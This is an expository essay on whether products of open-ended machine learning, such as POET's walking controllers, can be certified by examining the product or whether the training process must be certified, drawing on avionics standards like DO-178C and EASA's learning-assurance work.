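# Certifying the products of open-ended training versus certifying the training process

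## What open-ended training produces and what there is to certify

Open-ended training is machine learning in which the training program keeps producing new tasks and solutions to them, which an observer cannot predict but can learn from once they appear. Ordinary training starts with a task that people have set, such as labelling photographs or winning a board game, and ends when the system does it well. Open-ended training has no set endpoint. It is inspired by biological evolution, which has been producing both problems and solutions for billions of years.

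The product of open-ended training is whatever the training leaves behind for use. Some products could do damage, such as a robot controller that fails on a staircase. The usual safeguard for machines that can hurt people is certification, in which an authority weighs the evidence and formally accepts the machine for a stated use. Certifying the product of open-ended training is awkward because nobody could have described it beforehand. Once the training has stopped, though, the authority can examine the product like any other object. The question is whether that examination can be enough, or whether the authority must also know how the training went.

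### One run of POET

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, trained two-legged walkers in a two-dimensional simulation while the same program generated the obstacle courses. A small neural network controls each walker's fixed body, which has motors at the hips and knees. The network takes 24 numbers as input, including ten distances from a simulated rangefinder, and returns four, one for each motor. A walker earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting its hull or straining its motors, and loses 100 if it falls. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the far end with a score of at least 230.

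A run begins with one flat course paired with one walker, whose network has random weights. The program then repeats three tasks in a loop.

1. **Making courses.** The program copies existing courses and alters them at random. Only a course whose walker already scores 200 or more can have offspring. The program changes some of the numbers that describe the parent (the height of the stumps, the width of the gaps, the roughness of the ground) and tries out a copy of the parent's walker on the result. A score below 50 means that the new course is too hard for now, a score above 300 that it is too easy, and the program discards both sorts. Among the rest it gives priority to courses unlike those it has used before. When the list of active courses is full, the oldest drop out.

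2. **Training walkers.** Each walker trains on its own course by a method called evolution strategies. The program makes 512 slightly different copies of the network, runs each on the course, and shifts the weights towards the copies that did well. With θ for the weights and E for the score on the course, one step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E(\theta+\sigma\epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_i$$

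 where n is 512, the ε are random perturbations, σ sets their size and α sets the size of the step.

3. **Moving walkers between courses.** At intervals the program tests every walker on every other active course, once as it is and once after a single training step there. If the best newcomer outscores the resident, it takes the resident's place.

The third job, moving walkers between courses, matters even on the simplest course in the system, where the final walker in one run owed its gait to training on a different course. The walker on this flat course first learned to shuffle along on its knees, which is good enough on flat ground. At iteration 400 the flat course produced an offspring with small stumps, and a copy of the kneeling walker went with it. The copy kept stumbling, and over several hundred iterations it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175 the program moved this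 upright walker back to the flat course, where it replaced the kneeling one and, with more training, reached a score of 349. Wang and colleagues also trained the kneeling walker for 3,000 iterations with transfers switched off. It stayed on its knees and reached 309.

Two POET runs with different random seeds end with different walkers. A random seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, and a different seed gives a different stream of numbers. POET uses these numbers to set the first walker's weights, choose parent courses, alter them, lay out the terrain and perturb the weights in every training step. A new seed changes the first steps only slightly, but the difference grows as the loop repeats. If a walker learns a little sooner, its course produces offspring sooner. Those offspring affect which later courses count as unusual, and the walkers trained on them become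 candidates for transfer to every other course.

Wang and colleagues ran POET three times, for about ten days each on 256 processor cores, and each run generated and solved its own collection of courses. Seeds matter in ordinary training too. In David Ha's *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design* (2018), whose network design POET borrowed, a new seed could lead to a different body and a different way of moving, but the task stayed the same.

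The three runs were similar at a coarser level. Wang and colleagues sorted the courses into three grades of difficulty, and every run solved some in each grade, including the hardest. Someone who had watched the first two runs could reasonably have guessed that the third would produce walkers able to cross very rough ground with wide gaps and high stumps, but could not have predicted the particular courses or gaits.

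Systems built on language models are even harder to repeat. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), which generates training environments as program code, produced significantly different environments in repeated runs from the same starting tasks. In *AgentGA* (2026), where AI agents evolve programs, two lines of work from the same start can go in quite different directions after an agent reads a different file first. Fixing the random seeds does not always make a run repeatable. *Habitats* (2026) fixes the seeds of its own random-number generators but sends none to Google's Gemini model, which it also uses, so an exact repeat of a whole run is not guaranteed. *MetaShare* (2026), on self-improving agents, reports that its protocol and aggregate results are reproducible but individual trajectories are not. An assessor who wants to know how such a system made a particular product will depend on the records of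 that run.

### Novelty and learnability

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, put this mixture of surprise and sense into a formal definition. They imagine an observer who watches a system's outputs arrive one after another and who keeps a statistical model for forecasting later ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the error in the observer's forecast of the output at time T when the forecast rests only on what came out up to time t. The system shows *novelty* if

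$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

In words: stop the observer's learning at any moment and pick any later output, and there will be a still later one that the observer would forecast worse. The system is *learnable* if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall T>t'>t:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

The more of the earlier outputs an observer has seen, the better the observer can predict any given output. A system is open-ended for a given observer when both conditions hold.

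A television showing random static is learnable, but it fails the novelty condition because nothing surprises the observer once they have worked out the statistics of the static. A television that jumps at random between unrelated channels keeps surprising the observer, but it isn't learnable because the earlier channels don't help predict the next one. Hughes and colleagues judge that POET meets both conditions, because random alterations keep producing unfamiliar courses, and each alteration is small enough that a course's ancestry is a good predictor of its features.

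However, POET meets the conditions for open-endedness only for a while. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) found in *Enhanced POET* that the original system stopped producing new solvable challenges after about 20,000 iterations, because its way of describing courses allowed only a few kinds of obstacle. Their improved version was still producing new challenges when the experiment ended at 60,000 iterations. Hughes and colleagues allow for this by calling a system finitely open-ended when the conditions hold up to some time horizon. No one has shown that any existing system is open-ended in a stronger sense.

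The novelty condition measures surprise against an observer who stopped learning at time t and judges the later output using only what they knew then. Hughes and colleagues compare this with what the economist G. L. S. Shackle called potential surprise, which is how surprised a person would be by an event if they still saw the world as they do now when it happened. The condition concerns what the observer doesn't know beforehand, and it doesn't limit what the same observer could learn by examining the output.

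### Predicting a product and examining it

Predicting what a run will produce is therefore a different task from examining the product afterwards. When the POET run began, nobody could have predicted that the flat-ground walker would inherit its gait from a course with stumps. Wang and colleagues concede of POET that "we have no way to know what it may find". After the run, however, they could report what it had found, and anyone could load the walker's weights, set it walking and measure its score.

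Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argue in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that prediction is hard because the starting conditions are so far from the eventual products that working out the effect of even a subtle change may be intractable. They propose measuring this difficulty by running a search for a fixed time, splitting it into copies with different seeds, and seeing how far the copies drift apart. They also allow for higher-level regularities of the kind that POET's three runs showed. Their evidence is more encouraging about what people can do with a product once it exists than about forecasting it. Foxes did not evolve to be tame, but breeders produced tame ones from them in about 30 generations.

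Some of the literature conflates the two tasks. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call an output certified as aligned when its expected departure from human values, calculated from what the observer knew before the output existed, is below a threshold. On their account, certification fails when a later output exceeds the threshold. This is a sensible way to describe the risk from a system that is still running, but it doesn't fit the assessment of a finished output, which the assessor has no need to forecast.

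The products may still be difficult to examine. Hughes and colleagues expect the outputs of open-ended systems to become harder for people to understand as they grow more complex, and Ecoffet and colleagues warn that a search which invents new kinds of neural network may produce objects that take inordinate effort to interpret. This difficulty comes from the object itself, not from whether anyone foresaw it. A surprising object can be easy to check, as the factors of a large number are once found, and an object that engineers planned in full detail can be very hard to check.

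### Policies, artifacts and the terms of certification

A product can be a policy or an artifact, and the two call for different checks. A *policy* is a trained rule that repeatedly maps what a system observes to what it does. In POET, a walker's policy is a network that chooses new motor commands at every step of a course, and each command changes what the walker senses next. To certify a policy, we need to know how it will behave across all the situations it may meet, and good performance in most of them can hide a weakness. For example, Hughes and colleagues mention strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself.

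An *artifact* is a finished output that people use or believe, such as a proof, an algorithm, an engineering design, or a research paper. Certifying one means checking that it is correct or does what its makers claim. Sheth and colleagues note that FunSearch, a system that evolves computer programs, needed about a million iterations to find a new rule for packing items into bins. Anyone can now try that rule. Hughes and colleagues use "artifact" more broadly, for every output, including policies. The boundary between artifacts and policies is not perfectly sharp, because a packing rule that runs all day in a warehouse is something like a policy.

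The remaining terms come from engineering. To put one of POET's networks into a real walking machine, a manufacturer would first need the network to be *frozen*, meaning that training no longer changes it. Freezing the network may or may not also fix the machine's behaviour. The manufacturer would then need a *specification*, an exact statement of what the product must and must not do, such as "reach the far end of the course within the time limit without falling". It would also need an *operating domain*, the stated range of conditions in which the specification must hold, such as limits on stump height, gap width and ground roughness. A product that does well inside its domain may do badly outside it. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of the cane toad, which people released in Australia to deal with a particular problem, but which didn't help and caused serious ecological damage.

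*Assurance* is justified confidence that the product meets its stated requirements. *Certification* is an authority's formal acceptance that the assurance suffices for a stated use. Either can exist without the other. A laboratory may have strong grounds for trusting a walker that no authority has examined, and an authority may accept a product on grounds that later prove inadequate.

Assurance draws on two kinds of evidence. *Product evidence* comes from tests, proofs and inspection of the product's internals. An example is the number of falls an assessor counts when running the frozen walker on a thousand newly generated courses from the operating domain. *Process evidence* is about how the product was made, and includes plans, reviews, training records and checks on data. An example would be a log of the stored courses on which a walker trained. POET stores each course with the random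 seed used to generate its terrain, so anyone can rebuild the course exactly.

Certifying a training process means that an authority accepts the way a developer makes its products, whatever techniques the developer uses. It is different from *process supervision*, a training technique in which the developer rewards a model for each sound step in its reasoning, rather than only for a correct final answer, as is more common.

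There are two rival views on what a certificate for such a product should be based on. On the first, evidence about the product can be enough, however strange the training was, because the product has stopped changing, the assessor can test it, take it apart and try to prove things about it, and its history has no further effect on what it will do.

On the second, assurance must also rest on evidence about the process, as it largely does for aircraft software, because no examination covers everything a complex product might do. Sheth and colleagues take a related position on open-ended systems that keep changing. They do not think a one-time evaluation after training can establish that such systems are safe.

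## How avionics certifies software through its development process

Aircraft software is the best example for the view that assurance must rest partly on the process. Regulators in this field have relied on process evidence for more than forty years, and the safety record is very good. Aircraft makers use two industry guidelines, ARP 4761 and ARP 4754A, to work out what a failure of each function could do to the aircraft. Software developers then follow DO-178, which the industry body RTCA first published in 1982. Version B came out in 1992. Version C, from 2011, keeps most of version B's text and adds supplements on newer techniques. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept DO-178C as one way, but not the only way, to show that software complies with their regulations.

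Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, uses the software that pumps fuel between an airliner's tanks to distinguish two kinds of requirement. Some concern safety, such as keeping the engines supplied and the weight balanced. Others specify for the programmer exactly how the pumps should behave. Most problems with aircraft software have come from the gap between the two.

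### From a hazard to a failure rate

The manufacturer first asks how the function could fail. The software might stop working, work wrongly, or act when it shouldn't. Rushby notes that stopping is often the least serious of these. A crew may quickly notice that the pumps have stopped, but not that the software is moving fuel into the wrong tank.

Next, the manufacturer grades each failure by its effects. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) has five classes, from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic", which means multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. If the fuel software could starve every engine over an ocean, that failure would be catastrophic. Under the FAA's guidance, it must be so improbable that nobody expects it to happen in the whole working life of all aircraft of that type, and no single fault may cause it. The manufacturer might therefore add a second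 computer or a separate low-fuel warning. Each addition can also fail, so the manufacturer repeats the analysis.

Engineers usually translate "extremely improbable" into one failure in a billion flight hours. Rushby shows where this number could come from. Take a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years:

$$100 \times 3{,}000 \times 33 \approx 10^{7}\ \text{flight hours}$$

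Suppose each aircraft has 10 systems, and each system has 10 ways to fail catastrophically. That makes 100 possible catastrophes. If the fleet is to get through its 10 million hours without expecting any of them, the rate for each one can be no more than about

$$\frac{1}{10^{7} \times 100} = 10^{-9}\ \text{per flight hour}$$

Accident statistics lead to the same figure. Before aircraft depended heavily on software, they had about one serious accident per million flight hours. System failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Dividing that rate among 100 possible catastrophes gives one per billion flight hours for each.

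Manufacturers now build some aircraft types in the thousands, more than this calculation assumes, and airlines fly them for more hours a year. With 1,000 aircraft and everything else unchanged, 100 failure conditions that each just met the limit would produce about ten catastrophes over the life of the fleet. Regulators have kept that limit anyway, as an aid to engineering judgement.

### Why developers show correctness instead of a rate

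Nobody can confirm a rate this low by flying the aircraft and counting failures. The fleet of 100 would need more than 3,300 years to log a billion hours.

Software also fails differently from a pump. Engineers can estimate how often pumps wear out by running many of them, but software doesn't wear out. It usually fails because somebody made a mistake in the requirements, design or code, and every copy contains the same mistake. The FAA's guidance therefore distinguishes an *error*, such as a design mistake, from a *failure*, in which a part no longer works as intended. An error can cause a failure, but it may remain in the software for years without doing so.

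Engineers did not always make this distinction. Rushby (2015) recounts in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that they first treated software as an accessory to mechanical and analogue equipment and used statistical testing to establish its reliability. Certification work in the late 1970s showed that programs had become complex enough for design errors to be a concern. DO-178 followed a few years later.

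In the resulting process, safety engineers analyse a description of the system and change it until they judge it safe. Software developers then show that their code does exactly what the description requires, which is why Rushby writes in his lecture slides *Scientific Certification* that "DO-178B is about correctness, not safety". If the code does what the description requires, it adds no hazards that the safety engineers haven't already considered.

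A catastrophic failure must be a hundred times rarer than a failure in the class below it. To meet this stricter requirement, the developer supplies more evidence that the software is correct, but DO-178C does not state how much any piece of evidence lowers the failure rate. Rushby connects the evidence to the failure rate through the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never suffer a safety failure however long it is in use.

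### Levels and objectives

The severity of the worst failure determines the software's *design assurance level*, which determines how many objectives the developer has to meet. The tolerable rates and DO-178B counts in the table come from Rushby's 2011 paper, and the DO-178C counts come from his 2015 report.

| Worst failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Level | Objectives in DO-178B | Objectives in DO-178C | DO-178C objectives requiring independence |
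|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 66 | 71 | 33 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 65 | 69 | 21 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 57 | 62 | 8 |
| Minor | no figure given | D | 28 | 26 | 5 |
| No safety effect | none | E | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An objective is a result the developer must achieve, by whatever method they choose. For example, the software requirements must comply with the system requirements. *Independence* means that someone other than the person who produced an item must verify it, as the engineering software company Ansys explains. Levels A and B differ by only two objectives, so much of the extra rigour at Level A comes from independent verification. The number of objectives drops most between Levels C and D, because at Level D developers no longer have to write the detailed low-level requirements that sit between the high-level ones and the code.

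Our fuel software is at Level A, so its developer has 71 objectives to meet. DO-178C does not explain why meeting them should make the software safe. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate '78*, a NASA report for the FAA, reconstructed the argument that the document implies. The argument is simplest at Level D, where it has two claims about the product: the high-level requirements faithfully refine the system requirements, and the executable code satisfies the high-level requirements. Further claims, which give reasons to be confident in these two, cover planning, checks on the verification work itself, version control, quality assurance and contact with the authority. On this reading, most of the process evidence serves to show that the product evidence can be trusted.

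### Tracing a requirement to code and tests

*Traceability* is the most direct way avionics certifies software through its development process. The developer keeps records that link every requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it.

Suppose the safety engineers set a system requirement that no engine may run dry while usable fuel remains elsewhere on board. A high-level software requirement might be that the software opens a transfer valve when a tank feeding an engine runs low, provided that automatic transfer is on or the crew has asked for fuel. Low-level requirements would specify which sensor to use, what "low" means in kilograms and how long the reading must stay low. Programmers write the code from these, and testers write tests from the requirements.

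A reviewer can follow the links down from the system requirement to check that the developer has left nothing out, and up from the code to check that it contains nothing that no one asked for. Some requirements, such as a limit on how often the valve may open and close, have no parent because they arose during the design. DO-178 calls these *derived requirements*, and the developer has to send them back to the safety engineers, who haven't had a chance to consider them.

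A test report is of little use unless the assessor knows that the version of the code that passed is the version on the aircraft, and that the tests came from the current requirements. Only records of the development process can show this. Rushby is a critic of aviation standards, but another version of his *Scientific Certification* slides defends them on these grounds against the common accusation that they focus too much on the process and too little on the product. The same argument applies to a frozen policy from open-ended training. An assessor who counts its falls on a thousand courses still needs to know that the manufacturer will install the same weights, and that the courses played no part in its training.

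### What MC/DC is for

DO-178 also requires developers to test the executable code, and at Level A the tests must meet a criterion called *modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC. A *decision* is a point where the program chooses between two branches, and its *conditions* are the separate true-or-false questions that determine the choice. To satisfy MC/DC, the tests must show that each condition can change the decision's outcome while the others stay the same.

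The decision to open the transfer valve has three conditions: the tank is low, automatic transfer is on, and the crew has asked for fuel. The valve should open if the tank is low and at least one of the other two is true. Four tests are enough:

| Test | Tank low | Automatic transfer on | Crew request | Valve opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
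| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the fuel level, and the outcome changes. The outcome also changes between tests 1 and 3, which differ only in automatic transfer, and between tests 3 and 4, which differ only in the crew's request. Trying every combination would take eight tests. With ten conditions there are 1,024 combinations, but MC/DC can need as few as 11 tests.

The obvious purpose of MC/DC is thorough testing. Rushby finds two more purposes in the rule that testers must derive their tests from the requirements and then measure coverage on the code. One is to force developers to write detailed requirements. If the requirement were only "transfer fuel when necessary", no tester could derive these four tests from it. Tests derived from the requirements can reach full coverage only if the requirements have nearly the same branches as the code.

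The other purpose is to expose unreachable code. If tests for every requirement still leave a branch unused, either a requirement is missing or the branch shouldn't be there. Developers can't safely ignore such a branch, because experience shows that code that looks unreachable sometimes isn't. An event the requirements didn't anticipate may cause it to run in flight.

A developer can therefore achieve full MC/DC coverage with tests that are very poor at finding errors. Rushby gives the example of an autopilot that works in pairs. The active unit follows complicated rules about when to enter roll mode, and the standby unit copies its partner. An automatic test generator that has to exercise the entry to roll mode will tend to take the shortest route, which is to put the unit on standby and have it follow its partner into roll mode. The test counts towards coverage but hardly exercises the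 complicated rules. Coverage is stronger evidence of good testing when someone who understood the requirement wrote each test for a reason, but the coverage figure alone doesn't show whether that happened.

Aviation thus uses both process evidence and product evidence, and the usual contrast between them is one of emphasis. Of the 71 objectives in DO-178C, 43 concern verification, according to *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle*, a paper from Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools. Developers have to test the executable code partly because they usually can't vouch for the compiler that produced it, and qualifying a compiler is very onerous. Aircraft makers also test the complete system heavily, although software developers claim no certification credit for this testing under DO-178B.

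### How the approval works

Regulators get involved long before the software is finished. The FAA first agrees with the aircraft maker on which regulations and special conditions apply, and the maker proposes how it will comply. For software, the developer sets out its approach in a plan and then gathers evidence that it has met each objective. Reviewers examine the work at several stages to check whether the developer is following the plan.

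In the American system, many of these reviewers are Designated Engineering Representatives, who are approved by the FAA but employed by the company whose software they review. Rushby concedes that this looks like a fox guarding the henhouse. The arguments for it are that insiders know the system better than outsiders could, and that the FAA could not otherwise supply enough people to check compliance with such demanding guidelines.

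At the end, the developer submits its records and the authority decides whether they are enough. The FAA certifies whole aircraft, engines and propellers rather than the fuel software on its own, because many dangerous situations arise when systems that seem separate affect one another. In one incident, false signals about a thrust reverser caused the slats on the front of the wings to retract during take-off.

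European guidance also comes close to approving a process in its own right. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) allows a company with an established DO-178B process to keep using it for new software. The process must have no known deficiencies and must not have changed significantly, and the company must already have used it for certified software of at least the same level. The company's history with the process counts in its favour, but each new program still needs its own evidence, including tests.

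### The safety record and its causes

Rushby wrote in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had ever been attributed to software error. In 2015 he added that investigators had traced some serious airliner incidents to faulty requirements, but none to faulty software. Software has also prevented many deaths. Half of all aviation fatalities used to occur when disoriented pilots flew sound aircraft into the ground or a mountain. A warning system that depends on software has largely eliminated these accidents.

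Rushby counts one accident with serious injuries and several incidents in which software played a part. He estimates that recent aircraft software may fail about once in 10 million flight hours, or more often. That is a hundred times the target rate for catastrophic failures, which is one in a billion hours. The comparison is rough because none of these events was a crash, but it is evidence against the idea that Level A software meets the target.

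It is also hard to tell how much of the good record is due to DO-178. Aviation has several other advantages:

- **Learning from accidents.** Investigators look into every accident and incident, and regulators use what they find in later standards.
- **Similar aircraft.** Passenger aircraft are all fundamentally alike, so one set of guidelines suits nearly all of them.
- **Slow change.** New generations of aircraft arrive every 10 or 20 years, which gives committees time to revise the guidelines.
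- **Experienced firms.** A small number of companies write most of the software. Many have a long-standing safety culture, and aircraft makers such as Boeing and Airbus have traditionally supervised them closely.

Which explanation is right matters to other industries because a document is much easier to copy than a culture. Rushby suspects that culture contributes a good deal to the safety record, since some of the flaws in the incident reports are so bad that he wonders how the software could have passed DO-178B. He was also worried that companies were sending software work to firms without a tradition of safety and supervising them less closely, which would not matter much if the record depended on the written objectives alone. Researchers have not been able to settle the question because companies don't publish their internal data, and outsiders learn about a development process mainly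 when something goes wrong.

### Software that met faulty requirements

Rushby reports that essentially all known failures of flight software came from improper requirements and none from programming errors. This is good evidence that DO-178 achieves its aim of making code match its requirements. It also shows a serious limitation, because code that matches improper requirements can still fail. Holloway and Graydon point out that DO-178C relies at its foundations on a separate safety process and on the system requirements it receives.

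In February 2005, an Airbus A340 was near the end of a flight from Hong Kong to London when two engines shut down and the crew found they were critically low on fuel. They declared an emergency and landed in Amsterdam. The aircraft had two fuel computers, which compared their condition so that the healthier one could send its outputs to the rest of the aircraft. Both had faults, and one could not send any outputs, but the comparison rated that one healthier and put it in control. The backup systems did not step in because they required a signal that both computers had failed. From Rushby's account, it seems that nobody had thought through how the rules would handle this combination of faults, and code that followed them correctly would still have left the aircraft short of fuel.

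The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed all 346 people on board. The aircraft had a new function called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. The software did what its requirements specified, and investigators did not attribute the crashes to a coding error.

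The mistake came at the beginning of the process, when Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and counteract it. The crews faced several alarms at once and did not respond as Boeing had assumed. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, the rule against single faults would have prohibited a design in which one bad sensor could cause it. After the crashes, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The FAA's 2024 guidance follows an instruction in that law to put more emphasis on documenting failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them.

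The crashes count against the record of aviation software if software failure is judged by what the software did to the aircraft. They do not show that DO-178 failed at its own task, and they give little support to the rival view that examining the product is enough. The MCAS code would have passed tests derived from its requirements, and a mathematical proof that it satisfied them would also have succeeded. To find the fault, somebody had to question the requirements themselves, for instance by putting ordinary crews in a simulator with a false sensor reading and all the alarms it would trigger.

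### "How hard we've tried"

Rushby's main complaint is that standards require effort when they should require results. He sums up their reasoning as "Because we cannot demonstrate how well we've done, we'll show how hard we've tried". Developers try harder on more critical software. He finds little evidence of which required activities work, and little evidence that doing more of them makes software safer. For example, some industries tell programmers to use only a supposedly safe subset of C. Rushby knows of no demonstration that the best-known subset is effective, and he knows of some experience to the contrary. He prefers tools that analyse the program itself and can guarantee that it is free of certain errors.

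The reply is that the objectives have worked as a whole, even if nobody can say what each one contributes. They reflect decades of experience, and a developer who drops one because it looks pointless may lose a benefit that nobody wrote down, as the hidden purposes of MC/DC show. Rushby favours a *safety case*, in which the developer argues explicitly that its particular system is safe instead of following a general standard, but safety cases have failed too. After a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, crashed in 2006, an independent review found the aircraft's safety case worthless.

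The safety record of airliners is a strong argument for continuing to certify them in much the same way, but it is weaker support for process evidence in general because it comes from a conservative industry that builds similar machines and tests them heavily. Rushby accepts that the approach works rather well, but he doubts that the record is much evidence about new kinds of system or new ways of making them. He thinks that as outsourcing weakens the old safety culture, certification may need to focus more on examining the requirements and code, and less on how developers produced them. A POET walker is a harder case than any he had in mind, because it has no earlier generation of similar machines and no written requirement to which anyone could trace a particular weight.

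## Whether open-ended training can itself be certified

No neural network has a written requirement behind each of its weights, even if its training was ordinary. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by SAE International and EUROCAE, the two industry bodies writing a standard for machine learning in aviation, names this as a gap in current certification. The machine works out the model's detailed design, and people can't trace that design directly to the functions the aircraft needs.

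EASA wants to fill the gap with *learning assurance*, its name for process requirements on data, training and verification. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the aim is to be confident that the training data is correct and complete and that the model will perform well on data it has never seen. This is the most likely route to certifying open-ended training, if it can be certified at all.

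### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw the development of an aircraft system as a V that runs down from the requirements to the detailed design and back up through verification. EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight control software, added a learning phase in the middle, which turns the V into a W. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps. *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, by the Airbus engineers de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, applies the early steps to a hypothetical tanker aircraft whose neural network must find an approaching fighter in a camera image so that the tanker can refuel it.

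1. **Requirements.** The developer states what the network must do and where. The Airbus network must locate two types of fighter, over sea and desert, under clear and cloudy skies. Its worst failure would be minor, so it is at Level D.
2. **Data management.** The developer collects and labels separate sets of data for training, validation and testing. The Airbus engineers refine "clear and cloudy" into four lighting conditions, such as a sunny morning, and require each one to make up a quarter of the images in most of the data sets. No image may belong to two sets. Real images don't cover all the conditions, so a simulator supplies more.
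3. **Learning process management.** Before training starts, the developer chooses the measures of performance, the kinds of network to try, the rule for picking a winner, and the hardware and software to train on.
4. **Training.** The developer trains and validates candidates in repeated rounds until one model is left.
5. **Learning process verification.** The developer runs this model on the test set, estimates how well it will do on new data, and passes its failures to the safety engineers.
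6. **Implementation.** The developer converts the model to run on the aircraft's computer, which usually differs from the one used for training.
7. **Inference verification.** *Inference* is the use of a trained model. The developer checks its speed and memory use on the new computer, and checks that the conversion has not cost it any of the accuracy it showed before.
8. **Independent verification of data and learning.** A separate check establishes that the data met the requirements and that the developer used it correctly throughout. Conventional tests of the whole system follow.

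A reviewer could trace a requirement for the fuel software to a line of code, but can trace the refuelling network's "clear and cloudy" requirement only to a percentage of images in the data set. The data set therefore fills much of the role that source code has under DO-178C, because the developer decides what should be in it before training begins and other people can compare it with the requirements.

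### The rules in late 2026

Learning assurance is not yet an established way to get a system approved. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly to comply with the European Union's AI Act. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

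Earlier issues of EASA's concept paper on AI covered systems that assist people or work alongside them. The draft released in June (EASA, 2026) adds operations with no human user present, as well as *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards instead of labelled examples. POET's walkers learn this way. The comment period ended on 12 August.

The standard from the two industry bodies, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is narrower. According to the 2025 presentation, the first issue covers only supervised learning, in which people supply the right answers, and only models that learn offline and stay frozen in service. It also stops at Level C, which excludes functions whose failure might be hazardous or catastrophic. After its first American ballot, the committee had about 1,800 comments to address and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*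 working group page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The committee has left reinforcement learning to a second issue, and an analysis of what that technique would need is due in June 2027.

A frozen POET walker would meet the condition that the model no longer learns, but the first issue of the standard would still not cover it because the walker learned from rewards.

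The committee has restricted the scope out of caution, and nobody has shown that reinforcement learning cannot be assured. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, an existing method for building safety arguments about learned components, and tries it on a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without hitting anything. However, the vehicle has a single task that people set before training, and open-ended training has no such fixed task.

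### What a POET run could supply

Suppose a manufacturer wants to put a POET walker into a real machine and tries to meet the objectives of learning assurance.

Before the run, the manufacturer could submit a thorough plan of the learning process, including the code, the shape of the network, the reward, the range of scores that makes a new course acceptable, and the rule for moving walkers between courses. An assessor could review all of this, but the plan could not describe the training that any particular walker will get, because the program decides that during the run.

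A manufacturer that already knows how the product will be used can write requirements before the run, for example that a machine must climb stumps up to a given height. But a developer who uses open-ended training to find out what is possible has no use in mind yet, so can write requirements only after choosing a product. Assessors can still hold the product to these later requirements, provided that nobody shaped them to fit its test results.

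Data is the main difficulty. The manufacturer could supply the program that generates the courses and, after training, a complete list of the courses with their seeds, but not a data set fixed beforehand. It also could not promise that, for example, a quarter of the courses would have wide gaps, because POET keeps courses for being new and neither too easy nor too hard. The assessor would have to use the log to measure how well the courses covered the operating domain. This means tracing each walker's ancestors from course to course, since the walker now on the flat course learned to stand on a different one.

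Training a new walker on the finished list of courses, treated as an ordinary data set under ordinary learning assurance, may not solve this problem for POET. Wang and colleagues found that walkers trained from scratch on hard courses that POET had solved got stuck. POET's walkers seem to have become good partly because of the route they took through the courses.

Each new course also needs a reason for being included. In the refuelling example, cloudy mornings are included because the tanker has to fly in them. POET's log records only how the program made a course, for example by copying a certain parent, raising the stumps, and finding that the result scored between the limits and was unlike earlier courses. Because the courses aren't linked to a requirement, they resemble the derived requirements that developers send back to the safety engineers under DO-178. The engineers can review a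 few dozen derived requirements, but a long run may produce far more courses than they could consider, so they would have to review the program that makes the courses and a sample of its output.

The objectives at the end of the process are much easier to meet. After the run, an assessor can generate new courses within the operating domain for the test set. Courses from the run are unsuitable because POET used scores on them to decide which walkers to keep and where to transfer them. Cima and colleagues warn that in ordinary learning, too, comparing several models on the test set can invalidate the test's intended guarantee. Implementation and inference verification are the same for a POET network as for any other frozen network of its size.

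Open-ended training can produce excellent records of what happened, but the link from requirements through data to behaviour is missing. An authority that required this link would have to refuse to certify the training process.

### Certifying limits and the spread of results

An authority could ask for a different kind of process evidence. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that whoever sets up an open-ended search controls its products only indirectly, by choosing incentives and surroundings. They compare the role to regulating an economy rather than designing a product. Such a regulator needs rules that hold whatever products appear, and some knowledge of how much the results vary. A certificate for open-ended training could be based on both.

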